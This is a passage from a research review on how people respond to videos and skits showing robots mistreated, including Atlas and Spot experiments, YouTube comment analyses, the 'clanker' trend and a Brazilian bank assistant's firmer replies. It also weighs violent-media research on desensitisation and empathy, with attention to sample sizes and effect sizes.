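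The analysis by Küster and colleagues can't show that videos of robot abuse change how people think about AI, because it combines viewers of the abuse clips with viewers of the harmless clips and compares them with people who saw a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The difference comes from seeing the advanced robot, Spot, instead of a Roomba, however Spot was treated. The study also had no group that watched nothing, so the Roomba may have lowered people's expectations instead of Spot raising them. The researchers suspect that people who had watched no clip would have been even less hopeful and less worried than the Roomba viewers.

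The questions covered what AI might do for people and to them, but not what people might owe an AI system. The experiment therefore shows that a short clip can shift people's expectations about the technology, at least for a few minutes. It does not show whether watching mistreatment shifts their moral concern for future AI.

### Knocking Atlas over

A group at the University of Würzburg ran the largest experiments with real footage, though they were testing whether pity could make advanced robots more popular. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022), in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*, showed 559 Americans one of two 50-second clips of the robot Atlas. In one, a man with a hockey stick keeps pushing a box out of Atlas's reach and finally knocks the robot to the floor. In the other, Atlas puts boxes on a shelf and walks over various surfaces. Before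 watching, half the viewers read that the robot could think and feel, and the other half read that it was a simple tool.

Participants who watched the attack reported much more empathy than the comparison group, averaging 3.45 against 2.35 on a five-point scale (d of about 0.8). Empathy was measured by how well the words "empathic", "softhearted" and "compassionate" described their feelings. Those who watched the attack also liked the robot slightly more (3.84 against 3.70). What participants had read about the robot's mind made no difference to either rating.

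In a second experiment, 396 people watched 80-second clips in which a narrator described Atlas as either a thinking and feeling co-worker or a tool. The attack still raised empathy, but only from 2.23 to 2.55 (d ≈ 0.26). It no longer made the robot more likeable. Liking was slightly lower after the attack (3.42 against 3.56), a difference within the range of chance. This time, people felt more empathy for the robot described as thinking and feeling (2.70 against 2.07) and liked it more, though the attack raised empathy about equally for both robots.

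Empathy fell from the first experiment to the second, which shows how much depends on details of the footage. One likely reason is that the harmless clips in the second experiment included a man pushing a box with a stick, which made the two versions more similar. The recruitment website and the soundtrack had also changed.

The effect of the attack splits into two paths here, as in the George experiments. The attack raised liking through empathy, by 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the second. Subtracting these from the total differences of +0.14 and −0.14 leaves a direct effect of about −0.26 in both experiments. Grundke and colleagues explain the direct effect by competence, since people expect machines to do their jobs and a robot that is easily interrupted and pushed over does its job poorly. That makes sense, because the attacked Atlas fails at its task while the other one succeeds.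 But the researchers measured empathy, like pain, through viewers' reports and did not assign it. A warm-hearted viewer will probably both feel for Atlas and like it, so the split between the two paths deserves the same suspicion.

Liking a robot is also different from thinking that people owe it anything. A side result is closer to that moral question. To check the clips for the second experiment, Grundke and colleagues asked a separate sample of 423 people how much someone had harmed the robot. On a seven-point scale, ratings averaged 3.60 for the attack clips, below the midpoint of 4, and 1.32 for the harmless ones. On average, then, people who had just seen a man knock Atlas down with a stick leaned slightly towards the view that he hadn't really harmed it.

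### How many people a small effect takes

In the larger George experiment, the effect of harm on perceived pain had a partial eta squared of 0.02. For two equal groups, this is equivalent to a d of about 0.29 (2 × √(0.02/0.98)). An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level requires about 15.7/d² people per group, which is roughly 190 per group, or 380 in all.

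The experiments can then be compared by how likely each was to notice an effect of this size:

| Experiment | People in the harm comparison | What harm changed | Chance of detecting d = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küster and Swiderska, faces | 253 | Pain and mind slightly up | About 62% |
| Wieringa and colleagues, smaller | 429 | Pain slightly up, overall mind unchanged | About 84% |
| Wieringa and colleagues, larger | 677 | Pain slightly up, overall mind unchanged | About 96% |
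| Küster and colleagues, clips | About 129 | No overall change in mind, Atlas more deserving of protection | About 36% |
| Grundke and colleagues, first | 559 | Empathy well up, liking slightly up | About 92% |
| Grundke and colleagues, second | 396 | Empathy slightly up, liking unchanged | About 81% |

The clip experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of finding an effect as large as the one in the George story. Its failure to find more perceived pain in the abused Spot and Atlas therefore doesn't contradict the harm-made mind, but it also doesn't show that the effect carries over from stories to the real footage that audiences watch. Testing real footage as well as the larger George experiment tested stories would require several hundred viewers, the same robot doing the same thing in both versions, and a third group who see nobody interfere or help.

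It is even harder to test claims that harm affects ratings of some robots more than others. If harm raised ratings by a d of 0.29 for a humanoid and not at all for a robot dog, comparing those two effects would take four groups of about 385 people, or some 1,540 in all, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of four averages instead of two. None of these experiments had close to that many participants. The apparent differences between Atlas and Spot, and between the emotional and unemotional George, are for now the least secure findings in this literature.

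## How audiences respond to mistreatment in public

Participants in these experiments watched what a researcher had picked. On YouTube, people choose what to watch, and some leave comments. These comments show how audiences react outside the laboratory, and they come from more people than an experiment could recruit. But they can't show whether a video changed anyone's mind, because nobody asked the commenters what they thought of robots beforehand.

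### A hundred thousand comments

Tolj and colleagues analysed 103,413 comments on their 13 videos of robot abuse, leaving out one video of a two-legged machine because it had only 169 comments. They used six programs to label each comment positive, negative or neutral. VADER scores words from a fixed list, two are language models that other researchers had trained on tweets, and three are small general-purpose language models (Gemma 3, Mistral and Llama 3.1).

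The programs often disagreed. All six gave the same label to 27,427 comments, about 27% of the total, and most of those were negative. Tolj and colleagues also looked at two larger sets, one for each group of three programs:

| Programs that agreed | Comments | Main pattern | Link between robot type and label (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER and the two Twitter models | 57,766 | Negative clearly ahead for delivery carts only; neutral nearly level for humanoids and slightly ahead for animal-like robots | 0.085 |
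| Three general-purpose models | 67,164 | Negative well ahead for every robot type | 0.061 |
| All six | 27,427 | Negative well ahead for every robot type | 0.032 |

The finding that most comments are negative depends partly on the method. The general-purpose models labeled most comments negative, while the Twitter models labeled most neutral or negative. Requiring all six models to agree removes many comments that one group labeled neutral and the other negative, such as jokes about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Most of the remaining comments have plainly emotional wording.

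All three links are very weak, so the type of robot hardly mattered. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, people were clearly angrier about a humanoid than about a spider-like robot, but the two studies measured different things. A three-way label can't distinguish mild pity from fury, so the robot's shape could affect how strongly viewers react without affecting whether their comments count as negative.

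Comparing the robot types is also close to comparing three videos. The 2016 Atlas film supplied 80% of the comments on humanoids, "Testing Robustness" supplied 92% of those on animal-like robots, and the video of a looted delivery cart supplied 59% of those on carts. These videos differ in much more than the type of robot. Two are company demonstrations, and the third shows a man insulting and robbing a cart in the street.

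### What a "negative" comment means

Tolj and colleagues wrote rules for the three general-purpose models to label comments as negative if they expressed pity, sadness, discomfort, anger at the mistreatment or moral condemnation. Predictions that robots would remember the abuse and take revenge also counted as negative, because the researchers associate such remarks with a fear of robots. A comment from someone who feels sorry for Atlas therefore gets the same label as one from someone who is afraid of it, although the two people might want very different things for future machines.

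The problem is smaller in the set on which all six programs agreed, because VADER and the Twitter models had classified most science-fiction references as neutral. None of these references appears among the set's negative comments, where the common phrases are sympathetic, such as "stop bullying" (241 times) and "poor Austin" (224 times), about a delivery cart. Together with variants of "feel bad for the robot", they appear 834 times, or about three times per hundred comments. Other comments surely express sympathy in other words, but these counts are weak support for the researchers' statement that most of the comments they analysed express concern for the robots' well-being. Tolj and colleagues also don't say how the rules classify insults aimed at the robot, so a comment such as "I hate these ugly things" might count as negative too.

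Jokes also make the sentiment labels hard to interpret. "Robot lives matter" appears 124 times among the comments that the general-purpose models all labeled negative, although VADER and the Twitter models mostly labeled it neutral. Some people may have meant it as a plea for the robot, but it is also a parody of Black Lives Matter, and the labels don't distinguish sincere uses from jokes.

Human annotators also had trouble with the labels. Two researchers independently labelled 900 of the most-liked comments and agreed on 76% of them. Agreement ranged from 82% for humanoids to 68% for delivery carts. Some of it would have happened by chance, since there were only three labels. Both annotators were women in their early thirties with similar educations, so a more varied pair might have agreed less.

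Tolj and colleagues then tested the programs on the 682 comments that both annotators had labelled the same way. The general-purpose models matched the annotators 82 to 85% of the time, the Twitter models 70 to 72% and VADER 63%. This test makes the general-purpose models look better than they are, because only they received the labelling rules and the test leaves out the 218 comments the annotators disagreed on. A more useful study would label what each commenter cares about, such as the robot, the attacker's character, the property or the danger to humans. Current language models are far stronger than those tested and could probably do that well.

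### Who writes the comments

Together, the 13 videos had about one comment for every 1,100 views. The clip of a half-dressed person straddling a delivery cart had one for every 260 views, while "Testing Robustness" had one for every 2,100. Shocking clips may prompt more people to comment. If so, comments overstate how strongly the typical viewer reacts, since indifferent viewers don't leave any.

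YouTube's users are also younger than the general population. Tolj and colleagues note that the dominant tone of early comments can shape later ones, and that some people write ironically or to amuse others. Hundreds of people writing "poor robot" under one video may therefore be matching earlier comments as well as expressing a feeling.

The study includes no comparison videos without mistreatment, so it can't be used to tell which comments are reactions to the abuse. Two earlier studies that Tolj and colleagues review give a rough idea of how people comment on robots when there is no abuse. One, of 2,067 comments on TikTok videos of delivery robots, found mostly positive remarks, with affection for the robots and sympathy for those that got stuck. The other, of 1,200 YouTube comments, found that fears of a robot takeover did not depend on how human-like the robots looked. Both sympathy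 for robots and fears of a takeover therefore appear in comments on videos that don't involve abuse.

The most-liked comments on the Atlas film were overwhelmingly about the short scenes with the hockey stick, not the ordinary tasks. Viewers evidently remember the part that looks like bullying, or at least want to discuss it.

Researchers could use comments to look for change over time, because the videos go back to 2015 and each comment has a date and an account name. They could find accounts that commented on several abuse videos over the years and check whether their tone became colder. But people who stopped caring would probably also stop commenting, so the remaining accounts would make the audience seem more sensitive than it is.

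### Imitation and empathy

A comment also doesn't show how its writer would treat a robot. Taeshik Gong, a marketing professor at Hanyang University in South Korea, studied how customers would treat a service robot after seeing someone else mistreat one. *Witnessing robot mistreatment* (Gong, 2025) reports two video experiments, with 200 and 320 participants. Unlike the YouTube study, they compare mistreatment with ordinary behaviour.

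Gong found that seeing the mistreatment made such behaviour seem more permissible, which raised people's own intentions to be uncivil. Seeing it also made the robot seem more of a victim, which led to empathy and then to stronger intentions to be helpful. The first path is a case of norm learning, and the second resembles dyadic morality.

In the second experiment, each participant saw a customer either mistreat a robot or treat it neutrally, and the robot was either more or less human-like. The more human-like robot strengthened empathy and reduced incivility. Gong also measured moral identity, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. People with a strong moral identity were less inclined to copy the mistreatment and more concerned for the robot.

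These findings explain how one clip could make some viewers kinder to robots and others ruder, with little change on average. But the evidence for these paths comes from mediation analysis, which has the same weakness here as in the George experiments. People who think rudeness to robots is harmless will probably both call it permissible and say they might do it, whatever they have just watched.

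The result for human-like robots is also less certain than the main effects. If the 320 participants were split evenly among the four versions, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the robots only if the effect of mistreatment was about 0.6 standard deviations larger for one than for the other. That is about twice the whole effect of harm in the larger George experiment, which was about 0.3. Both experiments also measured intentions straight after a video, and people may not act on those intentions in a real shop.

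Gong recommends that shops and hotels use signs and recorded reminders to discourage mistreatment (*Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*, Times Higher Education, 2026, sponsored by Hanyang University). The recommendation follows naturally from the imitation path, although the experiments didn't test any signs.

### Children in a shopping mall

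Japanese researchers saw children abuse a robot unprompted when they sent a remotely controlled humanoid, Robovie 2, through a shopping complex in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot politely asked anyone in its way to step aside and turned back if they refused. Some children kept blocking it on purpose. Several went on to kick, punch and shake it, and one called it an idiot eight times.

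Children in the mall abused the robot mainly when they were in groups with no adults nearby. Researchers therefore programmed the robot to estimate its risk from how long people had been interacting with it, how crowded the area was and whether the people around it were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, it moved towards taller people or a busier area. Abuse then became less common.

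The researchers also interviewed 23 of the children, aged five to nine, who had seriously abused the robot. Most said they had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed the abuse. Seventeen described the robot as human-like and three as machine-like. According to IEEE Spectrum, about half thought their actions were stressful or painful for the robot. In their own summary, the researchers refer only to a belief that the robot could perceive the abuse.

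The children's answers are evidence against the idea that people will leave a machine alone if they see it as human-like. They also fit poorly with dehumanisation, because the children could have excused the abuse by saying the robot was only a machine. But the team interviewed only children who had abused the robot. Other children in the mall may have seen it as even more human-like and left it alone for that reason. Young children are also still learning how to treat others, so adults might answer differently.

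Like a streamer such as IShowSpeed, the children had an audience, in their case their friends. The robot's reactions were also part of the fun. The abuse reached a much larger audience through an IEEE Spectrum clip called "Robot Tries to Escape from Children's Attack", which is one of the 13 videos that Tolj and colleagues analysed.

### The "clanker" skits

The "clanker" skits spread on TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2025. The insult comes from *Star Wars*, appearing in a 2005 video game and later in the animated series *The Clone Wars*. NPR's *It's 2025, the year we decided we need a widespread slur* (2025) describes a skit with more than 7.7 million views, set in 2044, in which a father meets his daughter's robot boyfriend. He coughs "clanker" and "garbage" into his fist and shouts that he doesn't want the robot near her. In another video, a man and woman yell the word at a real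 delivery robot as they drive past. Other people film apologies to their future robot overlords for having used the word.

Critics say the skits normalize contempt, mostly for people rather than machines. Many of the jokes draw on the history of American racism. The Daily Dot reports that some skits have characters called "Rosa Sparks" and "George Droid", and quotes a Black creator who calls the trend "stealth racism". Salon (2025) quotes social media users who see the jokes as an excuse for white people to come close to saying real slurs. Among student columns, Kaak's *Robophobia is all too human* (2025) says the skits let bigots use slurs with plausible deniability, and Student Life's *Clanker* (2025) argues that the word "clanker" "normalizes discrimination" for the audience.

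Adam Aleksic, a linguist who makes popular videos about words, told NPR that the slur creates an outgroup and treats robots like an ethnic group, so people who use it are "assigning more of a personality to these robots than actually exists". Aleksic also says in Rolling Stone India that a slur needs some personification to work at all. On this view, people who use the slur to belittle robots end up raising the robots' standing, because the insult treats them as having a person's standing to lose.

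Aleksic's point about language seems right, since people don't have slurs for ordinary appliances like toasters, but it is less clear that the word changes what anyone believes. People swear at their cars without coming to think that cars have feelings, and viewers can find the robot boyfriend, a fictional character, funny or pitiable without forming a view about real robots. The two readings are also compatible, because a viewer could come away seeing robots as more like people and feeling freer to insult them, much as the children in Osaka did. An experimenter could test the word's effect by randomly assigning people to watch either a clanker skit or the same skit with a neutral word, then asking what robots can feel and how people should treat them.

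Some people seem to use "clanker" to complain about companies, though both readings assume the word is about robots. Axios' *Clankers* (2025) quotes someone who needed urgent help from a bank, but "a clanker picked up". US Senator Ruben Gallego used the word to promote a bill that would let callers avoid automated phone systems. Aleksic also links its popularity to AI taking jobs. People who say "clanker" for these reasons may be angry at employers and have no opinion about whether a machine can be wronged, so the word's popularity is a poor measure of public views on AI moral status.

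### A bank's assistant that answered back

In the clanker skits the robot usually has to put up with the abuse. Bradesco, a large Brazilian bank, instead made its female-voiced virtual assistant, BIA, object to it. BIA received about 95,000 offensive and sexually harassing messages in 2020 and answered them meekly. In April 2021 the bank gave BIA firmer replies, such as "These words cannot be used with me or anyone else". It advertised the change on television and YouTube with a film in which women read out the abusive messages with the old replies and then the new ones.

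In *Real Harassment, Virtual Robots?*, Beatrys and Peruzzo (2025) studied the response to the film on YouTube, where it had 168 million views, 17,508 comments and more than 44,000 dislikes by June 2021. They each coded 200 of the 500 most-liked comments independently, compared their results, and grouped the 500 into four themes.

In the first theme, commenters dismissed the campaign as *lacração*, slang they used roughly as English speakers use "woke" as an insult. In the second, they accused the bank of hypocrisy. One wrote that real harassment is when banks keep calling a newly retired grandfather to offer him loans, and others asked why anyone was worrying about a robot while people were dying in the pandemic. In the third, which concerns BIA's status, they insisted that it was only a robot, joked about "robophobia", and complained that "even AI has more rights than me". In the fourth,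 they compared BIA's replies to the start of a robot apocalypse.

These comments are almost the opposite of "poor robot". BIA has no body that can stagger or fall, and the messages in the film were words on a screen, so little in it would prompt the sympathy that a kicked robot gets. The film also told viewers what to think, whereas viewers of the Atlas film became outraged on their own. And in Corridor Digital's clips, as in the experiment with Cozmo, a robot that resisted got a worse response than one that didn't. Any of these differences could explain the hostility, and they matter for future AI systems because many will have no body and will be able to object.

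Beatrys and Peruzzo blame the comments on misogyny and a wider panic about gender in Brazilian politics. They argue that people expect a feminised assistant to be docile, and that commenters resented one that wasn't. The comments partly support this, since many attack feminism directly. But the study has no male-voiced or neutral assistant for comparison, so we can't separate resentment of an assertive female voice from dislike of the bank or of being lectured. The researchers also don't count the comments in each theme. A comment's popularity depends on YouTube showing it and users liking it, which favours jokes.

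A similar argument began in October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. Dellinger (2026), in *Anthropic Moves Us One Step Closer to Making 'Clanker' a Slur*, reports that the rule covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Elon Musk wrote that cruelty to "something that believes it is experiencing pain" is not acceptable. Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans*, mocked him for caring more about machines than about the people he had harmed, which is close to what Brazilian commenters had said about the bank.

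Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, doesn't believe that language models are conscious but still thought the ban was probably a good idea. People can thus support a rule against cruelty to AI without thinking AI has a mind, much as Küster and colleagues found with viewers of the mistreated Atlas.

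## What research on violent media can and cannot add

People who have watched robot-abuse clips for ten years may see machines differently from people who have watched only one clip. Yang and colleagues worry that robot abuse could shape social norms, but no published study seems to have followed viewers of staged mistreatment for even a few weeks. People predicting long-term effects therefore tend to draw on research on violent television and video games, as Danaher did when he doubted that anyone would find clear evidence about robot cruelty.

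Carnagey and colleagues argue that people who get used to violence on screen also react less to real violence, which could make them slower to help a victim and readier to hurt someone. *Desensitized gamers?*, a brain study of adolescents, describes this desensitisation account. If the same applies to robot abuse, regular viewers will care less about robots, and perhaps about people as well.

Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman tested the account in 2007. Participants played a violent or a non-violent video game for 20 minutes, then watched ten minutes of filmed real violence while the researchers recorded their heart rate and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Those who had played a violent game had lower readings on both. This is evidence that violent games can dampen bodily reactions for a few minutes, but not that the effect lasts until the next day or that the players cared less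 about the people in the film. Szycik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2017) note in *Lack of Evidence That Neural Empathic Responses Are Blunted in Excessive Users* that other experimenters compared violent and non-violent versions of the same game and found no difference in heart rate or skin conductance.

### Two camps with similar numbers

*Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior* (2010) is a meta-analysis by Anderson and colleagues that pooled results from experiments, one-off surveys and studies that followed the same people over time. They concluded that violent games increase aggression and reduce empathy and helping. They estimated a correlation of 0.19 for empathy and desensitisation together, equivalent to a d of about 0.4.

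*Metaanalysis of the Relationship Between Violent Video Game Play and Physical Aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. Those who played violent games more were more physically aggressive later, even after the researchers adjusted for initial aggression. The link was 0.11 on a scale that works roughly like a correlation, and it fell to 0.08 after they adjusted for every other factor the studies had measured. In Dartmouth's *Analysis Links Violent Video Games to Increased Aggression* (2018), Hull calls the link clear.

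Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, is a prominent critic of these conclusions. Ferguson and Kilburn (2010) replied to Anderson that meta-analyses of the outcomes closest to serious aggression had found little evidence of a link. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059 between aggressive game play and later aggression. In the ten samples that followed the largest number of good research practices, the correlation was 0.012, which they could not distinguish from zero.

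*Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. They surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and the same number of parents or other carers. The teenagers listed the games they played and for how long, a coder looked up each game's official violence rating, and the carers rated the teenagers' aggression. The correlation between violent play and aggression was 0.01.

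In Przybylski and Weinstein's survey of teenagers, the raw correlation between playing violent games and aggression was 0.08, the same as Prescott and colleagues' adjusted figure. It fell to 0.01 after Przybylski and Weinstein adjusted for gender and for how aggressive the teenagers said they generally were. That adjustment is right if aggressive teenagers choose violent games. But if violent games make teenagers generally more aggressive, it removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for, and a survey at one point in time can't show which is true. The confidence interval for the 0.01 estimate runs from −0.08 to 0.10, so the survey is inconsistent with the correlation of about 0.21 in earlier surveys but compatible with 0.08.

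| Source | Outcome | Correlation with violent play | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Lower empathy, more desensitisation | 0.19 | 3.8% |
| Prescott and colleagues | Later physical aggression | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| Drummond and colleagues, all samples | Later aggression | 0.06 | 0.35% |
| Drummond and colleagues, ten best samples | Later aggression | 0.01 | 0.01% |
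| Przybylski and Weinstein | Current aggression, rated by carers | 0.01 | 0.01% |

### How much is 0.08?

Squaring Prescott and colleagues' effect size of 0.08 gives 0.0064, so violent games would account for less than 1% of the differences in aggression between young people, even if the link is entirely causal. The psychologist Johannes Breuer, quoted in Scientific American, notes that a common rule of thumb treats effects below 0.1 as "trivial". Drummond and colleagues adopted that threshold before they began, but they acknowledge that it is disputed, since one reviewer of their paper wanted about 0.04 and another about 0.2.

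Their main reason for the threshold is that flawed methods can produce correlations this small without any real effect. For example, a teenager who likes to shock researchers might exaggerate both how violent their games are and how often they fight. These exaggerations then look like a link between gaming and fighting.

Researchers who take small effects seriously point to the number of people exposed. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to a d of about 0.16 between two equal groups. Suppose that watching robot abuse shifted viewers' support for protecting robots by that much, and that half of them supported it beforehand. Support would rise to about 56% or fall to about 44%. A politician would notice that change, even though the effect would explain only a tiny share of the variation in support. So the important questions are whether the effect is real and whether it lasts.

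Drummond and colleagues found slightly weaker links in studies that lasted longer, which is some evidence against the argument that tiny effects add up over years of exposure. It is not strong evidence, because a study's length is the time between the first and last questionnaires, not the number of hours anyone played. A teenager's games from four years ago may predict today's behaviour poorly because the teenager has since changed games.

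### Publication bias and what counts as aggression

Publication bias arises when journals or researchers publish striking results and leave the rest unpublished, so a meta-analysis of published work overstates the effect. Anderson and colleagues saw little sign of it in their data. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017), in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior*, reanalysed the same data with more methods and found substantial bias in the experiments. After they corrected for it, the experimental effect on aggressive behaviour was very small. The experiments that Anderson and colleagues had rated best showed more signs of bias than the full set. The correlations from surveys seemed largely unbiased.

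Neither Prescott and colleagues nor Drummond and colleagues found publication bias among the long-term studies. Publication bias is therefore worst among short experiments that measure an outcome minutes after the violence. Most experiments on robot abuse have that design, and many have had samples so small that chance could produce a striking result.

Researchers can also get different answers from the same data by scoring aggression differently. In one common laboratory task, participants compete to react fastest and choose how loud a blast of noise their opponent will hear. Przybylski and Weinstein report that researchers have used this task in more than 125 papers and scored it in more than 155 ways. With so many options, even an honest researcher may settle on one that fits the hypothesis.

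Washington State Magazine's *The evidence that video game violence leads to real-world aggression* reports that critics also objected that some studies count aggressive thoughts or language instead of hitting. Prescott and colleagues counted only physical aggression. Drummond and colleagues then found an average correlation of 0.026 in studies that used a standardised measure of aggression and 0.113 in studies that did not. The average was −0.005 for clinically validated measures and 0.070 for the others.

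These comparisons are inconclusive, partly because a questionnaire that clinicians use to find troubled children may miss ordinary pushing and shouting. Only five samples used a validated measure, and both of the preregistered studies in the analysis were Ferguson's own. But studies whose literature reviews cited no opposing work found larger effects than those that did cite it (0.114 against 0.032), which suggests that researchers' expectations also inflated results on the other side. Research on abused robots could have the same problem, because its outcomes include pain, consciousness, sympathy, liking and several versions of moral patiency, and no two teams seem to use the same set.

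The American Psychological Association (APA) takes a position between the two camps. Its task force reviewed studies from 2009 to 2013 and concluded that violent games are linked to more aggression, more desensitisation and less empathy, according to *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior*. The task force found too little evidence to link the games to crime. The APA adopted a resolution on that basis in 2015, although its media psychology division has concluded that there is no actionable evidence that gaming makes young people aggressive. In 2020 the APA reaffirmed a small, reliable link with outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but said there was not enough evidence that games cause violent behaviour. That year, Drummond and colleagues argued that the APA should be more open about how small the long-term links are.

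### Weeks of play, then a test of empathy

Watching people hurt robots might change something closer to empathy than to aggression. Most experimenters have tested empathy after a single short session of violent media. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) report in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?* that participants in the experiments behind two major meta-analyses had played video games for a median of 15 minutes. They suspect that such experiments mostly detect priming, in which violent content briefly brings aggressive thoughts to mind, and that priming fades within about five minutes.

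In their own two-month experiment, they randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely or never played video games to *Grand Theft Auto V*, a crime game that rewards violence, to *The Sims 3*, a game about running a household, or to no game. The *Grand Theft Auto* group played for 35 hours on average and the *Sims* group for 32. The 77 people who finished came back at least a day after their last session, and many returned again two months later.

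Scores for empathic concern barely changed over the two months, going from 2.58 to 2.52 in the *Grand Theft Auto* group, from 2.64 to 2.66 in the *Sims* group and from 2.60 to 2.50 among people who played nothing. Kühn and colleagues ran 208 statistical tests on 52 measures of empathy, aggression, mood and other traits. Eight results were significant, fewer than the ten or so expected by chance. Only three of those eight were in the harmful direction.

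The finding is evidence against a large effect but tells us little about a small one. By a rough calculation, with about 25 people in each group, the difference between the two games would have to be about 0.65 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Anderson and colleagues' estimate for empathy is 0.4. Researchers who believe in the effect make a similar point in *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects*, arguing that some studies will miss a small effect. The two games also differ in many ways besides violence, and players of *Grand Theft Auto* can drive around for hours without hurting anyone.

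Szycik and colleagues studied people who had played far more, scanning the brains of 15 men who had played shooting games for at least four years and now averaged four hours a day, along with 15 men who had never played violent games. The players stayed off games for at least three hours beforehand. In the scanner, the men looked at drawings of people in painful, sad or neutral situations and imagined how they would feel. The two groups' brain responses did not differ, even at a looser statistical threshold, and neither did their scores on empathy questionnaires. *Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization on Empathy* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2017) likewise found no difference between 18 players and 17 non-players who looked at other people's pain.

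Groups this small can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Szycik and colleagues admit that the controls may also have watched violent films. The players did score higher on antisocial personality, but they think this trait may lead men to violent games rather than result from playing them. Comparing heavy and light viewers of robot abuse would have the same problem.

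### A violent game with the violence removed

*Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) reports the most careful of these experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 89 young men with little experience of violent games to play one of two versions of *Grand Theft Auto V* for seven hours over two weeks. In one version, players had to kill as many characters as possible, and they killed 2,845 on average. In the other, the researchers had removed the violence, and players photographed characters instead, taking 3,055 pictures on average.

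Before and after those two weeks, each man lay in a scanner while an actor posing as another participant appeared to receive painful or painless electric shocks. The man rated from 0 to 100 how painful each shock was for the other person and how unpleasant it was to watch. Compared with painless shocks, painful ones raised the first rating by about 56 points and the second by about 35. The study used these two differences to measure empathy and tested whether they shrank more among the men who had spent the two weeks killing characters in a game.

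Lengersdorff and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the gap in ratings between the two types of shock narrowed more in the violent group than in the other. Their Bayes factors favour no effect over a loss of empathy by about 3 to 1 for painfulness ratings and about 8 to 1 for unpleasantness. They say that the gap in painfulness ratings shrank by only 1.56 points more in the violent group, but this seems too low. They coded group, session and type of shock each as −1 or 1, so the difference should be eight times the model's coefficient of −0.78, or about 6 points. For unpleasantness, the same calculation gives about 4 points.

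A loss of 6 points out of 56 would be about a tenth of the men's empathic response, but the estimate is uncertain, ranging from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 3. The experiment is therefore good evidence that two weeks of virtual killing does not greatly reduce empathy, and weaker evidence that it has no effect. The researchers' simulations support this reading. For the unpleasantness ratings, the experiment had an 85% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3, but only a 50% chance for d = 0.2.

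After the two weeks, the men also looked at violent and neutral pictures. If anything, those who had played the violent version found the violent pictures slightly more unpleasant, the opposite of desensitisation. But the researchers gave this test only once, so they couldn't compare each man's reaction with his reaction before he played.

The brain scans add little. The men's ratings in one session correlated strongly with their ratings in the next (0.77 and 0.91), but the correlations for their brain responses to the actor's pain were close to zero in all three regions the researchers had chosen. Lengersdorff and colleagues write that they would not find the scans convincing on their own. The low correlations are a reason to trust ratings more than scans, since many of the claims about desensitisation, including some about robots, come from single scanning sessions with a few dozen people.

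The experiment also leaves out the people who may be most at risk. The participants were adult men who didn't usually play violent games, and the researchers paid them to kill characters. Regular players play for enjoyment and can spend about 16 hours on games in two weeks, more than twice the playing time in the experiment. Children might also respond differently.

*Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 review, still describes the evidence on desensitisation as inconclusive. It also describes Anderson's 2010 meta-analysis as having found only short-term losses of empathy, though the meta-analysis included studies that followed people over time. In another 2025 study, boys whose parents said they had watched more violent television before school age reported more hitting and threats 11 years later. That is a much longer period than in any of the game experiments, but the children were not randomly assigned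 to programmes, and parents who allowed violent television may have differed from other parents in ways that also affect aggression.

### Children who watch bullfights

Game characters are fictional, so killing them may teach players little about real victims. Bullfights are closer to robot abuse in some ways, because the victim is real but not human, and people perform the harm for an audience. *Effects of viewing videos of bullfights on Spanish children* (Graña, Cruzado and colleagues, 2004) reports a study of 240 children aged 8 to 12 from Madrid schools, most of whom were not very positive about bullfighting beforehand. The children watched videos of bullfights with different commentaries, and the researchers measured their aggression and anxiety with questionnaires.

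After a bullfight video with festive or aggressive commentary, boys expressed more aggression than girls, but this difference did not appear when the video gave no justification for the fight. Some children also seemed disturbed. The difference does not by itself show that boys became more aggressive, because boys often score higher anyway. But it changed with the commentary, which fits norm learning. Children may take a cheerful voice as a sign that adults approve of what is happening to the bull.

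In robot videos, the equivalent is the laughter on a stream or the calm of the engineer with the hockey stick. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (2003), a review by researchers who believe that violent media have harmful effects, lists other features that can change the effect, including an attractive attacker, viewers' identification with aggressive characters and what parents say. By that reasoning, a popular streamer who punches a robot in front of his fans should have more influence than an anonymous engineer, but nobody has tested this.

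*Emotional impact of watching bullfighting shows in Spanish and Portuguese children* (Guillén-Corchado, 2024) compared 86 children who had watched bullfights with 42 who never had. Those who had watched scored higher on positive feelings and on several ways of coping with problems. This doesn't show that bullfights are good for children, because families that go to them may be closer, more rural or more sociable than others, and children who were upset by their first bullfight may have refused to see another.

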